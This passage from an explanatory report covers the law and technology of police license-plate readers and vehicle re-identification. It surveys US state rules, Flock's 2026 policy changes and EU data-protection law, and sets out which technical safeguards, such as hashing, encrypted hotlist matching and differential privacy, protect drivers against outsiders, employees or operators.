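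The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the narrower view. His office told police in a 2023 bulletin, quoted in ACLU of Northern California's *Response to the Office of the Attorney General’s Information Bulletin* (2024), that the law does not permit sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies. Escondido changed its practice. The Marin County sheriff had already agreed to stop such sharing in a lawsuit settlement announced by EFF, but that settlement doesn't bind other police forces.

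El Cajon refused to stop sharing data with police in more than two dozen states, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the city in October 2025, according to CalMatters (2025). In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the state asks the court to order the city to comply. The case was still in court a year later, according to *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026). So more than three years after Escondido's dispute, an agency that openly disagreed with the attorney general still had no final ruling on what the law's words mean.

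*Flock Safety class action alleges illegal sharing of license plate data* (Richards, 2026) describes a second lawsuit against the company, a class action that Daniel Javorsky and four other drivers filed on 25 November 2026. They allege that Flock's national lookup tool let federal and out-of-state agencies search Californian data, and that police in Mountain View, Los Altos and Ventura County found it had been switched on without their approval. The drivers want $2,500 per violation, or their actual damages if those are higher, and a court order to stop the sharing.

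Flock says it turned the tool off for California agencies in 2025. The drivers allege that data also got out in other ways. In April 2025, for instance, the California Highway Patrol allegedly searched the databases of 845 California agencies on behalf of federal immigration officers. Blocking federal logins wouldn't prevent such a search, because the person running it works for a California agency.

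No court has ruled on these claims, but Flock has conceded some related facts. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" and that Flock had run limited pilots with two federal agencies responsible for borders and homeland security.

### Sharing rules in the newer laws

Washington requires suppliers to switch off sharing with unauthorised agencies by default and to get an agency's consent before changing any settings. Defaults matter because busy police departments may never review them. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, describes a chief who hadn't known that the department had opted into nationwide lookup.

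Connecticut lets its police share data with forces in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island if those forces promise in writing not to use it for immigration enforcement or against people who received legal reproductive or gender-affirming care. Most other agencies, including federal ones, need a warrant. If Connecticut police suspect that an outside agency broke the rules, they must report it to the state council, which can cut that agency off. Connecticut still has to trust the other agency to keep its promise, and may never learn what happened to the data.

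Oregon also forbids unrestricted or ongoing access by outside agencies, but lets its own police pass on data that is relevant to a lawful search. People can sue a supplier that shares their data deliberately or through gross negligence (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). Legislators required end-to-end encryption but removed the definition of the term before passing the bill, so suppliers and police may disagree about what counts.

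### How Vermont police searched out-of-state cameras

Most Vermont police stopped using plate readers because of the state's restrictions, and officers told the legislature so. But VTDigger found that Vermont police had obtained more than 100 plate searches since 2023 through the New England State Police Information Network, a nonprofit that gathers intelligence for police. Its analysts searched Flock's network for them, and about 30 of the searches were for the Vermont State Police.

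In one case, a Hartford investigator posing online as a 13-year-old girl asked the network to help identify a Massachusetts man. The network identified the man and put a car associated with him on a Flock hotlist, and the investigator followed sightings of the car for a month. Police arrested the man when he travelled to Vermont, and he later pleaded guilty to a federal charge. But the car belonged to a relative, whose movements police had also recorded, and VTDigger knows of no evidence that the relative was ever a suspect.

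The Vermont police say they broke no law, and they may be right. The legislature wrote the rules in 2013 for small local systems, such as plate readers on patrol cars, and did not mention searches of other states' networks. Barbara Rachelson, a legislator who helped write the rules, wants the law to cover such searches explicitly. A state can limit its own cameras, but other states' cameras record its residents when they travel, so a rule on searches also has to cover data collected elsewhere.

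Before the town of Manchester, Vermont, changed its settings in March 2026, outside agencies ran millions of nationwide searches that included its five Flock cameras. State officials had told Manchester that its use was legal, partly because the information "wasn't stored", in VTDigger's words, and because the law wasn't intended for this kind of hardware. *Prohibition on use of automated law enforcement*, a section of the state code on Vermont Statutes Online, bans all public agencies from using plate readers. The code lists its start date as either July 2025 or July 2027. The later date seems more likely, since the present rules are due to expire in 2027.

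### Who can inspect the pictures and search logs

A Washington State judge ruled that images from Flock cameras in Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley were public records, even though Flock held them, according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*. The person who requested the images got none, because the system had already deleted them after 30 days. The ruling would have let residents see what their city collected, but it could also have let a stalker request images of a former partner's car without a police login.

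The legislature then exempted plate-reader data from public-records requests, except for some research uses, in the law that took effect on 30 March 2026. The exemption doesn't cover audit trails or other information about how an agency uses its system (Association of Washington Cities, 2026). This division is sensible in principle, because outsiders need to see what police searched for more than they need photographs of everyone's vehicles.

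However, Washington also requires agencies to partly redact plate numbers in the logs they release. Marci Bakely learned from published logs how often a police chief had tracked her, but she might not have found her car if the plate numbers had been partly redacted. Virginia exempts the logs entirely from its public-records law. Oregon requires agencies to publish monthly audits showing who searched, when and for what purpose, but the audits don't have to include the plate. One possible solution is to give drivers a private way to ask who has searched for their car.

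Virginia police must audit their systems at least every 30 days, and Washington agencies at least once a year. These audits are internal. In Norfolk, the auditors are understaffed, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). New Hampshire's attorney general can examine any police reader and the server behind it, and can seek an order banning repeat offenders from using the equipment. This allows checks from outside the police force but doesn't require them.

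In Oregon, the supplier provides the audits and police must publish them within two days, so they are harder for police to delay or edit. An auditor still has to compare the listed purposes with case files to find false ones. Agencies with existing contracts can keep those terms until renewal, so some of the new checks may start late.

### Flock's August 2026 changes

Flock announced its own set of rules on 13 August 2026, under which the default retention period would fall from 30 days to seven (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Flock says the new default applies to new police customers. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them, so the announcement alone did not shorten retention for any existing network.

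A feature called Evidence Mode lets detectives keep particular records for longer. An offence filter lets cities block outside searches for particular purposes, such as immigration enforcement. By the end of 2026, every police customer must turn on the audit tool, and officers must enter a case code for each search. They can skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator must then review the search. The software will also lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews the searches.

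Langley argues that customers own the data and should decide how to use it. He reports that the audit tool has contributed to arrests of officers and that more than a third of customers had adopted it, compared with the quarter reported elsewhere. He also claims fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. That figure counts only the mistakes that someone reported to Flock, so it doesn't measure the error rate. In Roseville, most of the alerts were misreadings.

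Marlow accepts that shorter retention may be a step forward, although the ACLU recommends 48 hours. He worries about what Evidence Mode will keep. If a search for a grey hatchback returns 25 cars and the system preserves all the results, it will keep sightings of 24 innocent drivers beyond the seven days. Langley writes that detectives can preserve "specific" data, but the privacy benefit depends on how specific the data has to be.

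Marlow also points out that nobody independent has tested the audit tool, so no one can tell from the arrests whether it catches 95% of misuse or 5%. He expects officers to get around the new offence filter and case codes, as they got around the earlier boxes for typing a reason. Case codes could work better than typed reasons, because an auditor can look up the case. They would work even better if Flock's software checked that the case existed and involved the vehicle, but Langley doesn't say that it will.

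Robert Frommer, the lawyer suing Norfolk, told Rankin and Lauer that the changes are "window dressing" because police still decide whom to search for, when judges should make that decision. Chuck Wexler, who runs a police research group, expects a balance to come more from each department's policy than from the company.

Flock's changes differ in how much they rely on honest users. Automatic deletion and a blocked connection restrict even a dishonest officer, if the department chose those settings and keeps them. One officer can defeat offence filters and case codes by entering false information, and internal audits work only if the department is willing to investigate its own staff. A department can also choose a longer retention period unless state law limits it. Outside inspection or published logs can show whether the department complied with any such limit.

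### When European law treats a car as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers plate readers through its general definition of personal data, which includes any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It lists identification numbers and location data as examples of identifiers. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. The same reasoning makes a privately owned car's plate personal data for police, who can look up its owner.

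A photograph with a legible plate is therefore personal data too. If the plate is illegible, whether the photograph is personal data depends on what else the operator has. A visible driver, a sticker with a phone number, or nightly pictures outside one house may be enough to identify someone.

A feature vector can be personal data even though it contains no name or plate. The GDPR's introductory text lists "singling out" among the ways of identifying a person, and re-identification software is designed to single out one vehicle. If the operator stores vectors with times and places, one legible plate is enough to link the hatchback's other sightings to its owner, so those sightings are personal data too. If a researcher received only the vectors, with no times, places or realistic way to trace the cars, the data might not be personal in the researcher's hands. The Court of Justice accepted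 in 2025 that the same data can be personal for the organisation that supplied it but not for the one that received it. The records from Shenzhen included times and camera locations, so replacing the pictures with vectors would probably not have satisfied European law.

European law limits how long operators may keep such data but sets no fixed number of days. Under the GDPR, an operator may keep it only as long as its purpose requires. Police investigating crimes follow a separate directive, which uses the same definition of personal data and requires time limits for deleting data or reviewing whether it is still needed. Police logs must also show when and why someone looked at a record and, as far as possible, who did. These rules cover appearance data even though they do not list features such as dents or roof racks, but an operator can more easily dispute what "as long as necessary" means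 than a fixed limit of 21 days.

The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The Act defines these systems as ones that identify people from their biometric data, meaning characteristics of their body or behaviour. Vehicle re-identification uses features of the vehicle, such as a dented bumper, so the ban doesn't cover it, even if it reveals the same journeys as face recognition would. The ban could apply if the camera also recognised the driver's face through the windscreen.

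Software that looks for suspicious journeys may fall under other parts of the Act. The Act prohibits using only a profile of a person to predict that they will commit a crime, and it classes police profiling in criminal investigations as high-risk. Under EU law, profiling includes automated analysis of a person's movements. The Act's introductory text exempts customs tools from the prohibition if they use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs may be and don't profile individuals. A program that scores a particular driver's month of travel would be much harder to defend than one that flags a road, which would probably be allowed.

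## Technical safeguards and what each protects against

Engineers have proposed many ways to make vehicle records less revealing. How much each one helps a driver depends on who the driver needs protection from. An outsider might steal the records or find them on an unsecured server. An employee might use a work login to track a former partner, as dozens of police officers allegedly have. The operator itself might want to track people, lawfully or not, as the Border Patrol does when it looks for suspicious travel patterns. A safeguard can stop outsiders completely without limiting the operator at all.

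### Masking number plates

Before sharing traffic video, researchers usually run software that finds each license plate and blurs it or paints over it. Painting over is safer, because neural networks can sometimes reconstruct blurred detail (Ertan, Sahu and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Anonymization*).

The software also has to find every plate. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes a method that zooms in on each vehicle to look for its plate. It covered 95.5% of plates on a public benchmark, more than any other method in the comparison. On the researchers' own recordings it covered 93.4%, while another tool, EgoBlur, covered 40.7%. If each plate has a 4.5% chance of being missed, a car that appears in 20 pictures has a 60% chance of showing its plate in at least one (1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.60). The chance of showing a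 legible plate is probably lower, since small plates are the easiest to miss.

*Privid* (2021), which describes a privacy system for video, raises the more basic objection that software cannot flag what it has failed to detect. On one city street, a leading detector missed 76% of the people and vehicles.

Even perfect license plate masking leaves the rest of the car visible. Tang and colleagues masked the plates in the CityFlow dataset with software and then corrected the result by hand. Their best model in 2019 ranked the right vehicle first for 51.7% of queries, in a test with 333 vehicles. Models also match vehicles well on VERI-Wild, where the plates are masked. If a car's plate is visible in one picture, its number can therefore be linked to masked pictures of the same car.

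Alvar and colleagues apply the same idea to image features. Their system compresses the features of a traffic scene before sending them to another computer. It applies the most compression to features that carry plate information but contribute little to the traffic analysis. This makes it harder for the receiving computer to recover a plate, but the method isn't meant to stop it from recognising a dent.

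Masking is still worth doing before publishing video, because it prevents strangers from looking up the owner of every car in it. It prevents the operator's employees from doing the same only if the operator has deleted the original video. It doesn't protect against an operator that wants to track cars, because that operator won't use it.

### Removing or replacing whole vehicles

Hiding the whole vehicle also hides its dents and stickers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SVIA* that hiding faces in street images is not enough, because vehicles and buildings can also reveal locations and journeys. Their software divides an image into regions, generates substitutes for the sensitive ones and blends them into the scene.

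Ertan and colleagues remove the object altogether. Their software outlines it, fills the gap with generated background and checks whether the neighbouring objects are still recognisable. They tested this by removing people from a large collection of everyday photographs, over half of which contained someone. Object detectors trained on the altered pictures kept 87.5% of their original precision, compared with 74.2% when every picture containing a person was deleted instead.

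The results would be less encouraging for traffic cameras, because engineers use them to study vehicles. Removing the vehicles would leave video of an empty road, so engineers couldn't count cars or time their journeys. Replacing each car with an invented one would preserve the count. But to measure journey times, the software would have to give a car the same substitute at every camera, and anyone could then follow the substitute.

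*Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images* (2022) describes a way to alter pictures of people that deliberately gives all the pictures of one pedestrian the same virtual identity and keeps them suitable for re-identification. The altered images hide a person's appearance from outsiders but still show where that person went. Authorised users can also reverse the alteration.

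### Hashing the plate number

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same plate always gives the same string, and no formula turns the string back into the plate. An agency might therefore store hashes and describe its records as anonymous.

An attacker doesn't need to reverse the function, because it is possible to hash every plate and see which result matches. Seven characters, each a letter or a digit, allow

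36⁷ ≈ 78 billion plates

Seven-character plates have about 78 billion (roughly 2³⁶) possible combinations, which a computer testing a billion hashes a second could try in about 78 seconds. Real plates follow patterns that reduce the number further. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), a critique of a British statistics project, puts the minimum for safe hashing at 2¹¹² equally likely inputs.

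Using a deliberately slow hash function gives limited protection, because the attacker needs to try only plates that exist. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need almost 250 years to try all 78 billion possible plates. But California has only about 30 million registered cars, according to the Educated Guesswork blog post *Privacy for license plates*. One processor could try their plates in 35 days, and a thousand processors could do it in under an hour. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) describes the same weakness in hashed device numbers. These numbers have 48 bits, but manufacturers have used only a small part of the range.

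An agency can mix a secret key into each plate before hashing it, so that an outsider without the key can't test guesses. The operator and any employee who can use the key still can. The hashes also still link a car's sightings, and a few known sightings may be enough to single out the car. If the agency destroys the key every night and starts with a new one, it breaks the links between days, unless it has stored pictures or feature vectors with the hashes.

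More elaborate hashing can also leak information about where a vehicle went. In one proposed traffic system, each checkpoint hashes every passing vehicle with 200 functions and keeps only the lowest value from each function. Engineers can compare these signatures to estimate how many vehicles passed both of two checkpoints. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) shows that someone who computes a target vehicle's hashes can look for them in the signatures. If one is there, the vehicle almost certainly passed that checkpoint. On average, the attack narrowed a vehicle's possible path to 10% of the checkpoints. It worked best in rural areas, where fewer vehicles pass each checkpoint and each one is therefore more likely to have produced one of the 200 stored values.

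The Educated Guesswork post goes further with a thought experiment in which the plate itself changes. A small screen would show a new number every day or two, computed from a secret that belongs to the car. Police could link the numbers only with a private key, and each use of the key would be recorded. The author doesn't expect anyone to adopt the idea. Appearance matching would also undo much of the benefit, since a dented grey hatchback is still recognisable when its number changes.

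### Are feature vectors anonymous?

The companies and agencies behind the Shenzhen and Jinan records replaced each picture with vectors of 256 numbers and kept secret the neural network that computed them. Yu and colleagues say this makes it "impossible to infer the real-world vehicle plate ID". They also left the vectors out of their published data, which contains only journeys labelled with arbitrary vehicle numbers.

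The claim concerns only whether someone can recover a plate number from a vector. The vectors can still link sightings, since Yu and colleagues used them to reconstruct journeys. But most of the weight in their comparison went to the plate vector, which must contain some information about the characters to distinguish one plate from another.

Whether anyone could extract it is less certain, because the research on reconstructing pictures from vectors is mostly about faces. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) generated realistic faces from recognition vectors, recovering the person's identity and, to some extent, the pose, lighting and background, which such vectors are supposed to discard. Keeping the network secret is not a complete defence, because *Vec2Face* (2020) describes reconstruction from a "blackbox" network, whose internal workings the attacker can't see.

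These attacks often fail. *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations* (2023) cites an earlier method whose reconstructions identified the right person 52.2% of the time. The paper's own reconstructions, made under harder conditions for the attacker, were up to 56% as effective, which implies a success rate of up to about 29%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

*DiffMI* (2025) argues that a reconstructed image breaches privacy if people or software recognise it as the same person, even if the pixels aren't exact. A reconstructed image of a car might show only a typical grey hatchback, which would identify nobody. The plate vector is more worrying because someone able to run the secret network could feed it pictures of possible plates and look for the closest result, as with hashes. Changes in angle and light would make the answer less certain. None of these studies tried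 this with vehicles, so the evidence doesn't justify the word "impossible".

A person can follow a particular car without a reconstruction. An employee with access to the network can photograph a neighbour's car, compute its vector and search for similar ones. An outsider who has only the stored vectors, times and places can start from a sighting they already know about.

*Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* (2023) shows that these two kinds of privacy are separate. The researchers altered data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames, so that others couldn't reconstruct recognisable pictures of people. They then trained a second network to reverse the alteration, and it failed. As the researchers intended, software could still match people across cameras. Similar protection for drivers would hide their faces but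 still allow their journeys to be tracked.

### Federated learning

Training a re-identification model normally means collecting pictures from many cameras in one place. With federated learning, the pictures stay where they are. Each city trains a copy of the model on its own pictures and sends only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / N) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from city k, nₖ is the number of pictures it used and N is the total. The server sends the average back, and the cities repeat the process.

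Zhuang, Gan and colleagues applied federated learning to pictures of pedestrians in *Optimizing Performance of Federated Person Re-identification* (2022). One of the researchers worked at SenseTime, which supplied the Shenzhen vehicle records. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes versions in which each camera or each dataset is a separate participant.

An outsider who breaks into the central server finds no pictures. But *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) lists several attacks on trained models. In one of them, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

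Federated learning doesn't protect drivers from being tracked with the finished model. Police can search for a particular grey hatchback just as easily whether or not the engineers pooled their training pictures. Federated learning may even make tracking easier, because cities that can't legally share pictures can still build a better model together.

### Checking the hotlist inside the camera

A plate reader can send hotlist alerts without storing reads of plates that aren't on the list. The camera keeps a copy of the hotlist, checks each plate against it as the car passes, reports any match and immediately deletes the other reads.

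In the earlier example, a million reads produced 48 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The camera would keep those 128 records and delete the other 999,872. Most of the records it kept would still belong to innocent drivers, so somebody would have to compare each picture with the wanted number and delete the misreadings.

The same design works less well when cars are matched by appearance. In the earlier example of a city-wide search, one wanted car produced about ten false matches a day. With a hotlist of 100 cars described by their feature vectors, the cameras would keep about 1,000 false matches a day.

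Deletion protects well against outsiders because it leaves little to steal apart from the matches and the hotlist. It also stops an employee from looking up where an ex-partner's car was last week. However, EFF's *Automated License Plate Readers* notes that police officers can create their own hotlists, so the employee could still add the car and receive alerts from then on, but this would leave an entry that an auditor can find.

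An operator that wants to track everyone can turn off deletion, and a driver passing the camera cannot tell. An operator that does delete the data loses the ability to search past sightings, as police do under New Hampshire's three-minute retention limit.

### Matching encrypted plates

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, can hide the passing cars from the police server and the hotlist from the camera. Researchers had matched encrypted plates by 2016 (*Secure Matching of Dutch Car License Plates*), but such methods were slow. *Towards real-time privacy-preserving video surveillance* (Bentafat, Rathore and Bakiras, 2021) reports that an improved version still needed seven seconds to check one plate against 2,500 others.

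Bentafat and colleagues made this much faster by storing the encrypted hotlist in every camera. The police server turns each wanted plate into a number x, encrypts it and sends it out. When a car passes, the camera turns its plate into a number y. For every entry on the list it then computes, still in encrypted form,

r × (x − y)

where r is a new random number. The camera sends the results to the server, which holds the decryption key. If the plates match, x − y is zero and so is the result. If they differ, the random multiplier hides the difference, and the server learns only that this car isn't on the list. The camera never learns who is.

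After a match, the server can request the picture. It first has to prove to the camera that the result was zero, which prevents it from requesting pictures of other cars.

Checking one plate against 3,000 entries took 232 milliseconds on a laptop standing in for the camera and 75 milliseconds on the server, and required sending 375 kilobytes. One of Oakland's plate readers, with about 6,000 reads a day, would need to compute for about 23 minutes a day and send a little over 2 gigabytes, which seems manageable.

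Plate readers make mistakes, and one wrong character would hide a match. Bentafat and colleagues therefore offer a second version that leaves out each character in turn and compares the rest. With plates of up to eight characters, it sends eight results per entry instead of one. The size of the encrypted numbers suggests that the 375 kilobytes are for the simpler version, in which case the second version sends about 3 megabytes per car. It also wrongly reports every car whose plate differs from a wanted one by a single character.

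Matching by appearance is harder because two pictures of the same car never give exactly the same vector. Bentafat and colleagues built a system for faces, which pose the same problem. It computes encrypted distances between vectors of 128 numbers, then scrambles and shuffles the distances before the server checks whether any is small enough to count as a match. This reveals a little about the distances to the server, so the researchers couldn't prove the system secure as they did for plates. For 1,000 suspects, the camera would need about 4 gigabytes of precomputed values, or about 67 gigabytes at the same precision for a vehicle model with 2,048 numbers per vector. Encryption also wouldn't prevent false matches between cars that look alike.

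The researchers acknowledge that the main limit is that the server can add an innocent person to the list. No cryptography of this kind can verify that a plate belongs there. For the system to restrain the operator as well, a judge or an independent agency would have to approve each entry before it goes to the cameras.

### Searching encrypted records

Detectives can't use a hotlist when they don't yet know which car they want. They may instead have lists of the vehicles recorded near three burglaries and want to know which vehicle is on all three. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presents a privacy-preserving way to do this with phone records. Its example is an FBI case in which agents collected the records of about 150,000 phone users from around three robbed banks and found one phone that had been at all of them.

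In this design, a repository stores the records encrypted with the keys of several agencies. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one that always gives the same output for the same phone number. Once all have done this, they can see which encrypted entries occur in every list without knowing whose they are. They decrypt only those entries, and if there are too many, any one agency can block the decryption by deleting its temporary key. A test with 150,000 records and three servers took 10.5 minutes.

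The method finds only exact matches, so it would work with plate numbers in place of phone numbers if the cameras read them correctly, but not with feature vectors.

Splitting the decryption keys protects against a dishonest employee much better than ordinary encryption does. If an agency holds the key to its own encrypted database, a thief can't read the stolen files, but an officer with a login sees the same results as before. Nutt, Yang and Fu, at the University of North Texas, propose encrypting plate-reader records so that police can retrieve them only with legitimate cause. The protection depends on how well the person or process in charge judges what counts as legitimate.

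The European Patent Office's *Privacy-preserving evidence in ALPR applications* (2015), a published patent application, describes a system that encrypts the first picture of a car with a key based on details such as the plate number and the time. The system can rebuild the key only after linking that picture to a later one, for instance by visual matching. This would suit average-speed cameras, which need evidence only against cars that drove too fast between two points. But a key made only from a plate number and a known time would be as easy to guess as a hashed plate, so the full design would need another secret.

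### Adding noise to traffic counts

Traffic planners often need only totals, but even a total can reveal something about an individual car. If a camera on a private road counted 12 cars last night, someone who knows about 11 of them can infer that there was a twelfth. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about any one car from such totals.

The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are the same except that one vehicle is missing from D′. A method A is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

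Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.5, adding or removing the car's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the published number is only weak evidence about whether the car was there.

The usual way to achieve this is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true total. Small amounts of noise are more likely than large ones, and the average size of the noise equals its scale:

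scale = Δ / ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one vehicle can change the results. If each vehicle adds 1 to a single count, Δ is 1 and the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. About 95% of the time, the published count is within 6 of the true one, which hardly matters on a road with 5,000 cars an hour.

Now suppose a city publishes counts from ten cameras and one car can pass all of them. The car can change all ten counts by 1 each, so Δ is 10 and every count needs noise of scale 20. The 95% range grows to about 60 either way, which is still fine for the main road but useless for a lane with 12 cars. *VideoDP* (2019) describes the same problem in video, where a vehicle count has a sensitivity of 1 but queries that combine thousands of frames can need so much noise that the answer is useless.

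*Privid* describes a system that applies this to raw video. Analysts submit their own software, which may track cars, read their plates and compare them across cameras. The system cuts the video into short chunks, runs the software on each chunk separately, and gives the analyst only a total of the results with random noise added.

Because an analyst may be dishonest, the system assumes that one visible car could change every row the software produces for a chunk. The greatest number of affected rows is

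Δ = R × K × (1 + ⌈ρ / c⌉)

where R is the maximum number of rows per chunk, K is how many times the car appears, ρ is the longest time it stays in view and c is the length of a chunk. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.) If a car appears once for up to 30 seconds, the chunks last 5 seconds and each can produce 10 rows, then Δ = 10 × 1 × 7 = 70. With ε = 0.5, a simple count needs noise of scale 140, against 2 when the operator trusts the counting software. For a daily total of 50,000 cars, that is still an average error of only 0.3%.

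*Privid* reports accuracy of 79% to 99% relative to the same queries without privacy protection. The lowest figure came from counting people who walked towards a campus during one day. Part of that loss came from cutting up the video, which makes it harder to see where someone is heading. The most relevant test for re-identification used the recorded journeys of 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal, to simulate 105 cameras. The system estimated that, averaged over a year, 131 taxis a day passed both of two cameras, with 99.8% accuracy. Answering such a query requires matching vehicles between the cameras, but the analyst never sees which vehicles they were.

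The guarantee weakens the more often a car appears. Suppose the operator chose settings that allow for two appearances a day. A commuter who drives past twice a day appears 14 times in a week, so the protection for whether the car came by at all that week weakens from ε to 7ε. With ε = 0.5, the factor of 1.65 rises to about 33. The protection for any single day stays the same.

The system's designers also assumed that drivers trust the camera owner, who keeps the original video, so the system doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or an operator that tracks people. It can't find a stolen car either, because its designers excluded searches that require identifying an individual. Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain*, add that noise doesn't suit tasks that need an exact answer, such as charging tolls.

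### What each safeguard stops

Most of these methods fail against a determined operator because the operator decides whether to use them. The exceptions require someone else to control part of the system, such as a second agency with its own key or an independent body that approves the hotlist and runs the cameras. Some drivers try to defeat recognition themselves, but this may be illegal and doesn't protect anyone else on the road.

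| Safeguard | Outsider who obtains the data | Employee who misuses access | Operator that wants to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked plates | Hides the number, but the car stays matchable | Works only if the originals are gone | No protection |
| Removed vehicles | Strong where the software finds every vehicle | Works only if the originals are gone | No protection |
| Hashed plates without a key | Almost none | Almost none | No protection |
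| Hashed plates with a secret key | Hides the number, but not the links | Works only if the employee can't use the key | No protection |
| Feature vectors instead of pictures | Partial, and sightings stay linked | None if the employee can run searches | No protection |
| Federated learning | Protects training pictures only | Protects other sites' training pictures only | No protection |
| Deletion inside the camera | Strong, except for matches | Blocks past searches, but not new hotlist entries | Works only while the operator leaves it on |
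| Encrypted hotlist matching | Strong, and hides the hotlist too | Blocks past searches, but not new hotlist entries | Works only if others control the list and cameras |
| Search with split keys | Strong | Strong unless all the agencies cooperate | Works only if another agency can refuse |
| Noisy counts | Strong for the published totals | No protection | No protection |
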